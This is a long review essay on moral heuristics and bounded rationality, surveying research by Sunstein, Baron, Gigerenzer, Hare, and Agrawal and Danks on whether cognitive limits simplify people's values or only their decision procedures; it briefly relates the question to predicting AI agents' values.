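# Moral rules of thumb, limited minds and the simplicity of values: what the human evidence shows

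## What it would mean for limited minds to have simpler values

People make moral judgments with little time, limited attention and a working memory that holds only a few items at once. They often rely on a simple rule, such as "don't lie", "keep your promises" or "wait your turn". Psychologists call such a rule a moral heuristic, a rule of thumb that ignores part of the available information. The idea builds on the work of Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who argued that people rarely find the best possible answer to a problem and instead settle for a good enough one they can reach. Since 2005, when the legal scholar Cass Sunstein published an article on moral heuristics, psychologists and philosophers have argued about how much of ordinary morality works this way.

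From here it is a short step to a claim about what people care about. The argument goes:

1. Human minds are limited.
2. Limited minds rely on simple moral rules.
3. So limits push values toward simplicity: a limited agent ends up caring about fewer or simpler things than an unlimited one would.

Hardly anyone disputes that human minds are limited. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, lists three limits that all humans share: a short life in which to learn, a single brain with fixed processing power, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another. *Less is More* (2025) treats the brain's limited capacity as "a design principle for parsimony and simplicity", but it is about how neurons code information, not about moral values. People have a computational reason to rely on moral rules, since checking an act against a fixed rule takes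 less work than tracing its consequences, as *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) points out. Moral philosophers have recommended rules for much the same reason.

The argument needs a further step to get from premises about how people decide to a conclusion about what they value. Whether limits simplify values matters for predicting what artificial agents will come to value. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) stresses that AI systems also work under limits of computation, time, money and data, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo has suggested that such agents may reorganise their values into simpler, broader ones. Knowing an agent's limits helps to predict its values if those limits simplify values, but helps much less if they simplify only the way it decides.

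### Values and decision procedures

A value, here, is something a person treats as mattering in itself when judging what to do. A decision procedure is the steps by which the person reaches a judgment, and those steps may use far less than everything she values. For example, a nurse at a walk-in clinic might call patients in the order they arrived, even if that puts a man with a sprained wrist before a woman with a fever. She values need, fairness and probably some peace in the waiting room, but her procedure uses only arrival times. She has forty people waiting and no time to examine any of them, and the rule is fair enough that nobody argues with it.

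Philosophers drew this distinction before psychologists made much use of it. Critics of act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being, objected that nobody could apply it in practice. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that they had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, connects the same distinction with R. M. Hare and Peter Railton. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules. So a person who thinks that only outcomes matter could follow rules without contradicting that view.

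Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, give a small worked example in which limits alone reverse a moral choice. A moderator has to deal with polarisation in a group of five: two extremists, two moderates and a "connector". She can sanction the extremists only, or the extremists and the connector. She always judges how well the group is doing by the same measure, which falls as members become more polarised and as they disagree more. Only her foresight varies. Looking two steps ahead, she scores the wider sanction at −0.088 and the narrower at −0.297, so she sanctions all three people. Looking ten steps ahead, she foresees the backlash, scores them at −0.715 and −0.581, and spares the connector, which is also the best choice over an unlimited horizon. A moderator who puts the extremists and the connector in one category has to treat them alike, so she cannot spare the connector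 however far ahead she looks. The model fixes the moderator's values by assumption, so it cannot show whether limits change values, but it does show that crude judgment is compatible with values that are not crude.

We can test whether a person's values are simple, or only her rule of thumb, by relaxing the limits that make the rule useful or by raising the stakes. The nurse could have a quiet afternoon, a colleague to help with assessments, or a patient who turns grey in his chair. If she now goes by need, then need mattered to her all along and the queue was a shortcut. If she keeps to the queue even when time, stakes and help have all increased, the rule starts to look like something she values for itself. Wu, Ren and colleagues varied the stakes in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, with a doctor in place of the nurse. They told some participants that ten waiting patients had mild to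 medium symptoms and told others that the symptoms were medium to severe, but kept the gap between the first patient in line and the sickest one the same. They asked both groups how acceptable it would be to treat someone out of turn.

If the richer concern returns in this test, that is good evidence that it was already there, but a failure to return is harder to interpret. The nurse may not value need, she may have used the rule for so long that she no longer notices when other concerns apply, or she may have thought about it and decided that queues are fair. Help is especially awkward to vary, because a colleague who explains why the woman with the fever should go first may be teaching the nurse a new concern.

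Nadurak (2018), in *Two Types of Heuristics in Moral Decision Making*, defines the distinction more exactly. He counts a feature of an act as morally relevant for a person if she would, on rational reflection, accept it as a direct ground for moral assessment. A full assessment uses all the features that are relevant for her. A heuristic one uses only some of them, or substitutes an irrelevant feature that is easier to bring to mind, such as what other people usually do. On this definition, two people can apply the same rule while only one of them uses a heuristic. Someone who thinks that motives, consequences and rules all count but checks only the rule is using a heuristic, while a strict believer in rules who does the same is making a full assessment, because nothing else is relevant for her.

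### Three meanings of "simple"

Nadurak's two people look alike from outside because "simple" can mean several things. A person's morality could be simple in that she uses few cues, which are features of a situation that a judgment can depend on, such as intent, harm or a promise. She could also value few things in themselves, or have one value that outweighs all the others whenever they conflict. On a busy day the nurse uses a single cue, but she values several things, and none of them always outweighs the others.

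A person who values few things may still need a great many cues to make a decision. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism*, utilitarians see well-being as what is valuable in itself. A hospital manager with that one value would still have to look into staffing, infection rates, travel times and who lives alone to judge which of two budgets would produce more well-being. A manager who valued both well-being and equality, and gave up some of each for the other, would be a cleaner example, because a single value trivially beats all the others. Caring only about consequences doesn't settle how many things a person values either, since that view has both hedonistic and pluralistic versions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

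A person with a dominant value can still have many other values. A pacifist, for example, may refuse to kill for any reason but weigh friendship, honesty, beauty and the welfare of animals case by case. Kanwal and colleagues model such a rule as a hard barrier. Every course of action that breaks it scores minus infinity, and the agent ranks the remaining ones by the same sum of welfare as before. The pacifist may also need many cues to apply her rule, since it isn't obvious whether giving a large dose of morphine counts as killing.

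Experimenters can observe which cues affect a person's moral judgments much more directly than they can observe the person's values. They can change the intent behind an act, or the harm it does, and record whether the judgment changes. They have to infer how many things the person values, and that inference is risky. Kanwal and colleagues cite research finding that broad moral concern and sophisticated moral reasoning do not necessarily go together. Someone who divides food equally among a hundred strangers, for example, has broad concern but follows a simple rule.

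### One decision, a lifetime, several generations

The limits of human minds can affect a single decision, years of learning, or generations of teaching. The argument that these limits make values simpler could hold for one of these timescales and fail for another.

The effect is easy to demonstrate for a single decision. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which people had to say whether a word stood for a morally wrong action. When they had about half a second to answer, they wrongly condemned neutral actions 32% of the time and missed wrong ones 30% of the time. When they had 0.8 seconds, those error rates fell to 10% and 12%, presumably without any change in their values.

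It is less clear whether limits on learning simplify people's values. Griffiths points out that people must learn everything they know from well under a million hours of experience, whereas GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from a quantity of text that would take over 5,000 years to speak aloud. A learner with so little data needs strong prior leanings toward some conclusions over others. If those leanings favour simple moral rules, limits could shape what a child comes to care about as well as how she decides. But limits can also simplify a person's methods without changing the goal, as in Griffiths's example of the Rubik's cube. Any scrambled cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but a table of all the shortest solutions would be gigantic. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet. Morality may well be different, because a child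 learns what to aim for while she is still learning how to achieve it.

Across generations, the main limit is communication. Parents cannot copy their concerns into a child's head, so they rely on words, stories and example. Griffiths does not discuss morals, but the argument about limited communication extends to them naturally enough. A child can easily learn "don't lie" but may not learn the dozen reasons and exceptions behind it, and a generation that received the rule without the reasons might come to value the rule for itself. This is probably the most promising route from limits to simpler values. It is also the hardest to test in the laboratory, because giving an adult eight seconds to answer cannot change how she formed her values decades earlier.

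### Dilemmas and the dual-process model

Many experiments on limited thinking use sacrificial dilemmas, where harming one person would save several others. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the only way to save them is to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the man.

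Refusing to kill one person to save five is called a deontological judgment because it fits rules, rights or duties. Accepting the killing is called a consequentialist judgment, or often "utilitarian" by psychologists, because it fits the best total outcome. These labels apply to the verdict, whatever the reason for it. Someone may refuse out of respect for the victim's rights or because the thought of killing him makes her feel ill. Malle notes that most dilemma studies ask whether an act is permissible or appropriate, and that the pattern of answers changes when people are asked what they would do themselves.

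Bartels (2008) gives a reason to doubt that the deontological answer comes from a simple rule and the consequentialist one from a rich calculation. Someone who followed a broad ban on intentional killing might condemn both acts, and someone who only counted lives would accept both, so neither strict approach explains why people treat the two cases differently. People who do so are considering something besides the ban and the number of lives. The consequentialist calculation is also very simple here, since it only requires comparing five lives with one.

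In the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process model, fast, effortless thinking favours deontological judgments and slow, effortful thinking favours consequentialist ones. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) gives an everyday example of fast thinking: Bob badly wants something in a shop that he cannot afford, but leaves it there because of an intuitive rule against stealing, without adding up gains and losses. On Greene's account, Footbridge sets off a strong fast response that slower reasoning seldom overrides, and Switch sets off a weak one or none. So people with less time or attention should give fewer consequentialist answers, but tests of this prediction have had mixed results. Even consistent results in its favour would mainly support the premise that limited minds rely on rules. In the model, the same person has both responses, and a lack of time or attention would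 only affect which one prevails.

### How experimenters limit thinking

Researchers commonly restrict or encourage thought in the laboratory in four ways. In cognitive load studies, participants make judgments while doing a second task, such as remembering a pattern of dots on a grid. In time-limit studies, they must answer within a set time, such as five or ten seconds, or wait that long before answering. In fatigue studies, which psychologists discuss as "ego depletion", they first do something tiring or arrive short of sleep. In instruction studies, the experimenter tells them to go with their feelings or to reason carefully.

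None of these treatments is sure to work, so careful researchers add a manipulation check, which measures whether the treatment changed how people thought. They compare response times, score how well participants remembered the dots, or ask them how they reached their answers. Fast responses under a timer may show only that people obeyed the timer. Self-reports are even weaker evidence, because people have limited insight into their own thinking and like to give answers that look good (Isler and Yilmaz, 2022, *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*).

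Isler and Yilmaz compared the main techniques on 3,667 people online, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. (A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 pence, but 10 comes to mind first.) Telling people to rely on emotion lowered their scores by about 0.5 standard deviations, time pressure by roughly 0.4, and the milder of two memory loads by about 0.2. Time pressure also produced more wrong answers other than the tempting ones, which suggests that hurried judgments are noisier as well as more intuitive. Under the five-second limit, participants answered in time on only 30% of questions.

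Encouraging thought proved harder than preventing it. Telling people to rely on reason had no detectable benefit, and neither did making them wait ten or twenty seconds. Paying for correct answers helped, as did asking for written justifications and training people to spot common biases. These were reasoning puzzles, so the effect sizes may not carry over to moral questions. But if a study tests whether a richer concern returns by giving people more time, they won't necessarily use that time to think.

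Fatigue is the most doubtful of the four. Vohs et al. (2021) ran a preregistered project in 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants, using two procedures meant to wear down self-control. The effect on a later test of self-control was 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Genç Turhan and Kuşdil (2025) defend the effect, citing a different multi-laboratory replication that found a small but significant effect, and other work that found one with stronger manipulations. Until that dispute is settled, when a fatigue study finds no change in moral judgment, the reason may be that its participants were not tired.

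## The view that moral rules of thumb are shortcuts, useful or misleading

When a question is too hard, people often answer an easier one instead. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick called this attribute substitution in 2002. Suppose someone wonders whether more Americans die by suicide or by homicide. She doesn't know either death rate, but she can tell how easily examples of each come to mind, and murders come more easily because the news covers them. So she answers "homicide", usually without noticing that she has changed the question. She may then think more slowly about the answer and either correct it or keep it.

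Ease of recall is a good guide to how common something is when common things are also memorable. Otherwise, people predictably overestimate what is easier to recall, as when they judge homicide more common than suicide, which kills more Americans. An intuition can also persist after someone knows it is wrong. In one problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with discrimination, and most judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote that he knew the right answer, but a little creature in his head kept jumping up and down and shouting at him to read the description.

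Sunstein's 2005 article extended the idea to morality. Someone who is unsure what is right may ask what a trusted authority would think, or whether the case looks like one she has already settled. Sunstein observed that American law students facing a hard constitutional question often ask what Justice Antonin Scalia thinks, then either follow him or do the opposite. Most of Sunstein's examples, though, are plain rules, such as "do not knowingly cause a death" or "do not tamper with nature". He thinks these rules usually work well but go wrong when people apply them to cases where the reasons behind them are absent.

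On this view, a person's simple rules show how she makes decisions but very little about what she values. If she asks whether anyone broke a promise because that is easier than asking what is right, she still cares about what is right. But this assumes she is using the rule in place of a harder question, which is difficult to establish in moral cases.

### Looking for moral errors without an answer key

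We can show the error about Linda with elementary logic and check death rates by looking them up, but we have no comparable way to check moral judgments. A utilitarian may regard "never lie" as a rule of thumb for promoting well-being. Her critic can reply that promoting well-being is itself a rule of thumb, usually right but occasionally monstrous. Sunstein tried to avoid this dispute by assuming only that consequences matter in deciding what the law should be. He called this assumption weak consequentialism, and it leaves room for rights.

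The legal scholar Matthew Adler objected that Sunstein's claim that consequences count for something is too weak to show that a moral judgment is mistaken. Someone can accept that claim and still think consequences never outweigh the duty not to kill. To call her judgment a mistake, Sunstein needs the stronger claim that consequences often outweigh such duties, which she denies.

Sunstein describes a carmaker considering a safety measure that would cost $100 million and save four lives. The company will spend at most $10 million per life saved, so it rejects the measure. People tend to punish a company like this more severely than one that imposes a risk on its customers without weighing lives against dollars. Sunstein suggests that they are applying the rule against knowingly causing a death, and that the analysis counts against the company because it puts the expected deaths in writing.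 He also imagines two firms, each with ten million customers. One knows that its product will kill ten people, and the other knows that its product carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. The expected harm is the same, but he predicted, without collecting data, that people would punish the first firm more.

The philosopher Paul Weirich doubted that people reason so crudely. He suggested that they may weigh several considerations and object to a company profiting from disregard for life. Sunstein answered that Weirich had only replaced one crude rule with another. That reply seems too quick, since a person could object on reflection to profiting from other people's deaths. But Weirich had no evidence about how people reason in these cases either.

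Better evidence comes from a study of airbags by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, who asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill them. Over two-thirds chose the first car, and so accepted about twice the risk of death. When the researchers offered a plain choice between a 2% risk and a 1.01% risk, people chose the smaller one. Sunstein argues that people have a good rule, "punish, and do not reward, betrayals of trust", which makes sense for babysitters and security guards but not for airbags.

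Koehler and Gershoff disagreed with this reading of their own study. They argued that an airbag that kills its owner also damages trust in manufacturers and safety agencies and makes people feel more vulnerable. Sunstein replied that buyers would have to be remarkably altruistic to double their own risk of death for the sake of public trust. He also argued that their reasoning was circular, because a fatal airbag does this extra damage only if people are already especially averse to betrayal.

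The charge of circularity is fair if betrayal aversion is supposed to be a means to some other end, but not if people mind betrayal for its own sake. Sunstein allows that the aversion might be a taste, not a moral heuristic. The study also does not suggest that the participants were short of time, attention or memory. They had the figures in front of them, and the plain choice shows that people could compare such figures well enough. If "avoid betrayal" is a shortcut here, they must have learned it long before the experiment.

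### Baron's overgeneralised rules

In 1994 the psychologist Jonathan Baron argued that people learn a rule from cases where it serves a purpose and then apply it to cases where it doesn't. For example, it usually makes sense to condemn harmful acts more than harmful omissions, because the intentions behind them are usually worse. A murderer wants his victim dead, while a bystander who fails to help a drowning man may not want him to die. But some parents refuse a vaccine that carries a smaller risk than the disease it prevents, because they would rather let harm happen than cause it. Their intentions are equally good whether or not they vaccinate, so the usual reason for judging acts more harshly doesn't apply.

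Overgeneralisation and attribute substitution operate on different timescales, although Sunstein treats them as much the same thing. Someone who substitutes an easier question does so each time she judges, and she might stop if she had an hour to think. That hour wouldn't necessarily help if she had overgeneralised, because she would have made the mistake over years of learning and might no longer remember what the rule was for. Baron notes that many people prefer harmful omissions to harmful acts even when they see the two cases side by side. His account leaves more room than Sunstein's for mental limits to change what people value, because a person may come to care about a rule for its own sake after it has lost its purpose.

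Baron and Ilana Ritov also studied punishment by asking people to set penalties for companies whose vaccines or birth control pills had caused harm. In one version, a higher penalty would make the company try harder to produce a safe product. In another, it would make the company more likely to withdraw the product, leaving only less safe ones on sale. Most people set the same penalty in both versions, and so did most of a group of judges. Baron thought most of them hadn't noticed the incentives. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's explanation was that people know a court's job is to decide what the defendant deserves, and that legislatures and agencies have the information and powers to deal with the wider effects. A juror who ignores those effects may still care about them but think they are somebody else's responsibility.

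Another difficulty is that Sunstein has a different heuristic for nearly every case. *Heuristics, Biases, and Philosophy*, a commentary on his article, counts this in his favour, because his moral shortcuts are tools for specific problems, whereas ease of recall is a general habit of mind. The psychologist Philip Tetlock objected that if there are almost as many heuristics as judgments to explain, the theory has to predict when people will use each one. Ulrike Hahn and two colleagues added that every legal rule eventually gives a bad result in some case, which is why laws accumulate exceptions. A rule's occasional bad answers are therefore poor evidence that people use it as a shortcut. Evidence about how people reach the judgment would be more useful.

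### How to tell a shortcut from a principle

The legal scholar Barbara Fried raised the most important objection here. A shortcut is a way to reach a goal. When people guess how many words in a novel end in "ing", everyone knows the goal is a correct count. But when someone says that a company should never knowingly make a product that will kill ten people, how do we know whether this is a shortcut to some other principle or a principle in its own right?

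Fried's example is the rescue of a small child who has fallen down a well. A society will spend millions and endanger rescuers to save her, but Fried expects almost everyone to refuse to spend a tenth as much on safety measures that would save a hundred lives. This is a mistake if the only aim is to save as many lives as possible. But people may also think it wrong to stand by while someone they can see is dying, in which case two of their values conflict. Fried proposed that a moral intuition should count as a principle if a person still holds it as an end in itself after examining it closely alongside their other principles. Nadurak's later definition of moral relevance relies on much the same test.

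Sunstein agreed that Fried's test might support many of his examples. He suspected that most people, unless very stubborn, would admit on reflection that their intuitions had gone wrong by their own standards. So the dispute becomes partly a factual question about what happens when people reflect.

Ritov thought that many of these rules would survive. She argued that people may be unaware that outrage is driving the punishment they choose, but they consciously hold and deliberately maintain a rule such as "do not play God". Her research with Baron concerns protected values, which people refuse to trade for anything else. A person with a protected value against destroying species may refuse to cause the extinction of one species even to save five others. The researchers have spelled out the outcomes and the person knows that acting would save more species, so the refusal doesn't look like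 a failure to think of the consequences.

Sunstein replied with a study by Baron and Sarah Leshner, which found that protected values become less absolute when researchers draw people's attention to the trade-offs. Tetlock had similar results from pilot work on genetic engineering. Most people opposed it at first, but opposition to designer babies fell when he asked them to imagine that China was raising its average IQ to 165 and winning all the Nobel prizes. But the psychologist Jonathan Haidt had interviewed several hundred people about harmless violations of taboos, such as safe and consensual sex between an adult brother and sister, and had never seen anyone say that their intuition was mistaken once they understood that no child could result. Instead, they looked for another reason to condemn the act.

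Even someone who gives up her opposition when the stakes are high enough may not have been using a shortcut, because she may have a real value that other values can outweigh. Her saying that the rule had never mattered in itself would be stronger evidence of a shortcut. Tetlock and his colleagues came close to separating these possibilities in a study of managers, which David Pizarro and Eric Uhlmann describe in their reply to Sunstein. The managers judged an employee who had failed to post a package on time, with either mild or severe consequences. Managers of all political views were harsher when the consequences were severe. The researchers then asked them how they would have reacted if the consequences had been mild. Liberal managers treated the difference as an error and reduced the punishment, while conservative managers thought it proper to punish according to the result. The severity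 of the consequences had affected both groups, but only the conservatives endorsed its influence. In Nadurak's terms, the liberals had used a heuristic and the conservatives may not have.

### What framing effects add

Hardly anyone would, on reflection, defend letting the wording of a problem influence their choice. In 1981 Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save no one. The certain option appealed to 72% of people, but only 22% preferred it when the researchers described it as one in which 400 people would die.

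McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments of this kind with 49,564 participants. When different groups saw the positive and negative wordings, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. But small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the published record, and suspiciously many results were right at the threshold of statistical significance. After a standard correction, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the pattern of results is symmetrical, the estimate fell to 0.22. For a choice between two options, that is roughly equivalent to 55% of people choosing an option under one wording and 45% under the other. The effect is still real, but much smaller than in the original experiment.

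McDonald and colleagues conclude that moral judgments are less reliable than some philosophers suppose, and that people should not trust them without further argument. It is harder to draw a conclusion about shortcuts, because Sunstein himself says that framing effects do not involve heuristics and uses them only as a reason to doubt intuition. About 85% of the pooled results also come from the disease problem or variants of it, so they provide little evidence about promises, lies or betrayal. Some researchers also deny that the problem's two descriptions are equivalent, because listeners can infer a recommendation from the speaker's choice of words.

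The effect shows that people's judgments can depend on something other than their values. Someone may care only about the number of survivors and still take a gamble when she reads about deaths but refuse the same gamble when she reads about rescues. It would be odd to say her values changed between the two questions. But these experiments do not show that she was short of time or attention, or that more of either would have made her more consistent.

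### Gigerenzer and the fit between rule and setting

Sunstein and Baron look mainly for cases where simple rules fail. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that simple rules often succeed because they suit the settings in which people use them. *Moral Satisficing* (Gigerenzer, 2010) extends this argument to morality. "Satisficing" is Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. On this account, moral behaviour comes from the interplay between mind and environment, and the heuristics behind it are good or bad only in relation to a setting. For example, sticking with the default option can keep an employee in a good pension scheme, but it can also keep her paying for a gym she never visits.

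His best-known example is organ donation. When he used the figures, about 28% of Americans were potential donors, against 99.9% of the French. Gigerenzer thinks that most people in both countries follow the same rule, which is to stick with the default if there is one, and that the gap comes from the different defaults rather than from generosity, religion or knowledge of medicine. In most American states people had to sign up to become donors, while in France they had to opt out. The figures come from work by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, who proposed in 2003 that countries should presume consent to save the lives of patients waiting for organs. They supported the proposal with laboratory and field evidence, and *Does changing defaults save lives* (2020) credits them with stimulating much of the later research on defaults.

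A later longitudinal study, described by Morais in *Do Organ Donations Increase After the Switch to an Opt-out Default*, suggests that switching to an opt-out default for organ donation may not be as effective as health systems hoped. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig urged legislators to take such evidence into account when he testified to a committee of the German parliament. Presumed consent can also create uncertainty about what the dead person wanted, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Opt-out defaults do not increase donation rates*.

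None of this refutes Gigerenzer's explanation of the 28% and the 99.9%, which is about who counts as a potential donor, not how many transplants take place. The uncertainty even supports his point. If nearly everyone stays with the default, a Frenchwoman who never opted out has told her family almost nothing about her values. It would also be rash to conclude that Americans care less about dying strangers. On this account, people's behaviour is a poor guide to how simple their values are and to whether those values are generous or selfish.

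Gigerenzer and Sunstein disagree less than they first appear to. Sunstein accepts that moral heuristics may produce better results than any feasible alternative, partly because people who weigh each case for themselves are tempted to favour their own interests. The two differ more in the evidence they look for. As Hahn and her colleagues point out, researchers in Kahneman's tradition identify heuristics by the errors they cause, while those in Gigerenzer's tradition identify them by their accuracy. Either side can check predictions about the sizes of cities, but there is no agreed measure of accuracy for moral judgments, so it is about as hard to prove that a moral rule fits its environment as to prove that it misfires.

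### Rules made for other people

The explanations so far attribute simple rules to the limits of the person who uses them, who lacks time or information or has learned badly. (Models that weigh the effort of thinking against its benefits are built on a more exact version of the same assumption, while the psychologists Karen Bartsch and Jennifer Wright doubt that mature moral judgment depends on rules at all.) But moral rules might also be short because parents must teach them and neighbours must enforce them, even if each person could handle far more complicated ones.

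Teaching is central to Hooker's version of consequentialism. He compares moral codes by what would happen if nearly everyone in each new generation accepted them, and he counts the burden of getting people to accept a code against it. A patient adult with a good memory might get better answers from a code with forty exceptions to "don't lie", but that code would take years to teach, and many children would learn it badly or not at all. The best code for a whole society may therefore be simpler than the best code for most of its members. This explanation still depends on human limits, specifically those of the people who find the code hardest to learn.

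A short rule is also easier to enforce. Other people can usually find out whether someone kept a promise, but they can hardly check whether he weighed the consequences honestly before breaking it. Sunstein makes a similar point about incest. Even if coercion and psychological harm were the only reasons against it, nobody would want family members to consider its merits case by case, and a flat ban prevents that.

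Will Bennis, Douglas Medin and Daniel Bartels argued in 2010 that researchers had been too quick to treat calculation as the ideal and rules as departures from it. Calculation reliably finds the best outcome only in a narrow range of cases, where people can foresee the consequences without ambiguity. Elsewhere, following a rule may have better results. Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move house and then gets a more enjoyable invitation. She might correctly work out that her friend could manage without her, but she may well overlook the effect on everyone who hears about it and wonders whether she can be relied on to keep her promises.

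Experiments suggest that this last effect is real. In 2016 Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett reported five studies of how people judge others by their answers to sacrificial dilemmas. Participants thought that people who gave deontological judgments were more moral and trustworthy, preferred them as partners, and trusted them more in economic games. Refusing to kill one person to save several can therefore earn trust, though the studies don't show that anyone refuses for that reason.

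An experiment that Jillian Jordan and her colleagues published in the same year tested the motive more directly. Participants could pay to help someone else, and could check the exact cost before deciding. More of them helped without checking when other people would know whether they had checked. Saving effort cannot explain this difference, because checking took no more effort when others would know about it. Participants who helped without checking were also trusted more than those who checked first, and they were in fact more trustworthy. The experiment involved generosity with small sums of money, so its results may not apply to rules against lying or killing.

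Even an agent with unlimited time and memory would have a reason to keep some of its rules simple, because other people would need to trust it. They could not see its calculations, and they would still need to know in advance what it would do. Whether the agent valued honesty in itself or only the cooperation that a reputation for honesty brings, more thinking time alone would not make it drop a simple rule of honesty.

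## The view that simple rules are the efficient choice of a limited agent

Sunstein and Gigerenzer both judge a moral rule by its results, but neither offers a way to calculate when a person should follow her rule and when she should stop and think. Researchers who study resource rationality try to supply one. Resource rationality means making the best use of limited thinking, weighing the time and effort it takes against the gain from a better decision. Someone who follows a crude rule may therefore be making no mistake, even if careful thought would have led her to a better act, because the improvement might not have been worth the effort.

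### Hare's archangel and prole

An earlier version of this idea comes from R. M. Hare, a utilitarian at Oxford, who gave a lecture on clashes between duties, *Moral Conflicts* (1978), and set out his answer at length in his 1981 book *Moral Thinking*. He imagined an archangel who can work out the consequences of every possible act without effort, and so has no use for rules. At the other extreme he put the "prole", who cannot reason this way at all and has to rely on learned rules. Hare called the archangel's thinking critical and the prole's intuitive. Human beings fall somewhere in between. They can think critically when they choose which rules to live by, and then apply those rules intuitively from day to day.

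On Hare's account, the archangel and the prole can have the same values. Hare thought that critical thinking should select the rules, so a well-taught prole serves the archangel's goals without being able to explain them.

It is harder to say when people should switch from one kind of thinking to the other. Hare said they should think critically when their rules conflict or when they have no rule for the case. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objected that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposed, so people would have to think critically very often. Hare regarded the right mixture of the two as a question for psychology. Agrawal and Danks say in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents* that he lacked the data and the mathematics to answer it.

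Any morality that bases its rules on consequences also faces two standard objections. One is what critics call rule worship. Rule consequentialists, such as Hooker, judge an act by the rules that would do the most good if nearly everyone accepted them. In 1930 the philosopher W. D. Ross imagined someone who could keep a promise to one person and produce 1,000 units of good, or break it and produce 1,001 units for somebody else. A rule consequentialist will probably tell her to keep the promise. But if she knows that breaking it would do more good, and her only reason for having rules is to do good, keeping it looks like rule worship.

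She could add an exception for cases like this one, but she will soon need another. Hare showed how quickly rules grow this way by writing out a principle with only a few qualifications, which came to 43 words. If she keeps adding exceptions, her rules will eventually recommend exactly the acts with the best consequences and be as hard to apply as act consequentialism. Philosophers call this objection collapse.

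### When it pays to think

Agrawal and Danks reply to both objections with a view they call maxim consequentialism. A maxim is a rule that gives roughly the right answer in many situations, and that a person should override in circumstances we can describe precisely. They compare maxims to the advice that chess players learn, such as "control the centre". A player who sees a way to force checkmate in three moves will give up the centre, because her aim is checkmate. She doesn't need a longer rule about the centre, since she can look further ahead when the position calls for it.

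Suppose that a woman's maxim is to keep her promises, and let the value of keeping this one be 0. Breaking it would either gain 2N or lose 2N, and she thinks these are equally likely. If she spends some time analysing the situation, she will find out which it is. Without the analysis, breaking the promise is worth 0 on average, so she may as well keep it. With the analysis, she breaks the promise only if she discovers a gain. If she discovers a loss, she keeps it and gets 0. So on average:

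value of analysis = ½ × 2N + ½ × 0 = N

Agrawal and Danks call this the value of computation. The analysis is worth doing only if N is greater than the value of the time and effort it takes. Suppose that time and effort are worth 3. If N is 1, the analysis would leave her 2 worse off on average than keeping her promise without thinking about it. If N is 100, it would leave her 97 better off on average, although she would still keep the promise half the time.

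The example assumes even odds only for simplicity. If she has learned that breaking a promise is better than keeping it only one time in a hundred, even with N at 100 the analysis is worth 0.01 × 200 = 2, which is less than the effort it takes. A reliable rule needs less checking than an unreliable one, so a sensible person may follow it automatically even when a lot is at stake.

When N is 1, the woman isn't worshipping her rule. She doesn't know whether breaking it would be better, and it isn't worth her while to find out. If she did know, she would do whatever was better. Her rule doesn't collapse either, because she can leave it as crude as "keep your promises" and simply think harder as the stakes rise. Agrawal and Danks give the example of a friend who asks where his weapon is. If you would merely prefer him not to have it, it may or may not be worth thinking about whether to lie. If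 he has become ill and you believe he will hurt someone, it obviously is. (They also cite experiments in which people gave away a smaller share of larger sums.)

This answer to rule worship has a drawback in Ross's example, where the agent already knows that breaking the promise would produce one more unit of good. She has nothing left to analyse, so a maxim consequentialist must tell her to break it, which Ross thought was wrong. Maxim consequentialists can reply that nobody in real life ever knows the totals so exactly, and that a gain of one unit would never be worth the effort of finding out. But someone who agrees with Ross about the imaginary case thinks promises matter in themselves, rather than as a shortcut, and the model, as Agrawal and Danks set it up, doesn't allow for that.

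The model also requires the woman to have some idea of N before she has done the analysis that would reveal it. If she had to calculate N exactly, she would first need to decide whether that calculation was worth doing, and so on without end. Agrawal and Danks suppose that people approximate the answer with little effort, and they cite work on online chess in which the time players spent thinking reflected how much they stood to gain from it. But someone who breaks promises too readily may never find out that they do, whereas chess players get a result at the end of every game. The model also doesn't settle McDonough's worry about conflicting rules, because it includes only one maxim. Agrawal and Danks suggest in a footnote that people might keep a default ranking of their rules and reconsider it only when that seems worthwhile.

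### Why it can be efficient to dwell on disasters

A person who does stop to think still has to choose what to think about. Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths (2014) illustrate the problem with Russian roulette. In the version that Agrawal and Danks use, a player has a five-in-six chance of a thrill worth 1 and a one-in-six chance of death, worth about minus a billion. Refusing is obviously right, but a mind that judges gambles by imagining a few random outcomes and averaging them will sometimes play. If each imagined round has a one-in-six chance of ending in death, a mind that imagines ten rounds will picture no deaths 16% of the time and decide to play. It would need to imagine 51 rounds to refuse 99.99% of the time.

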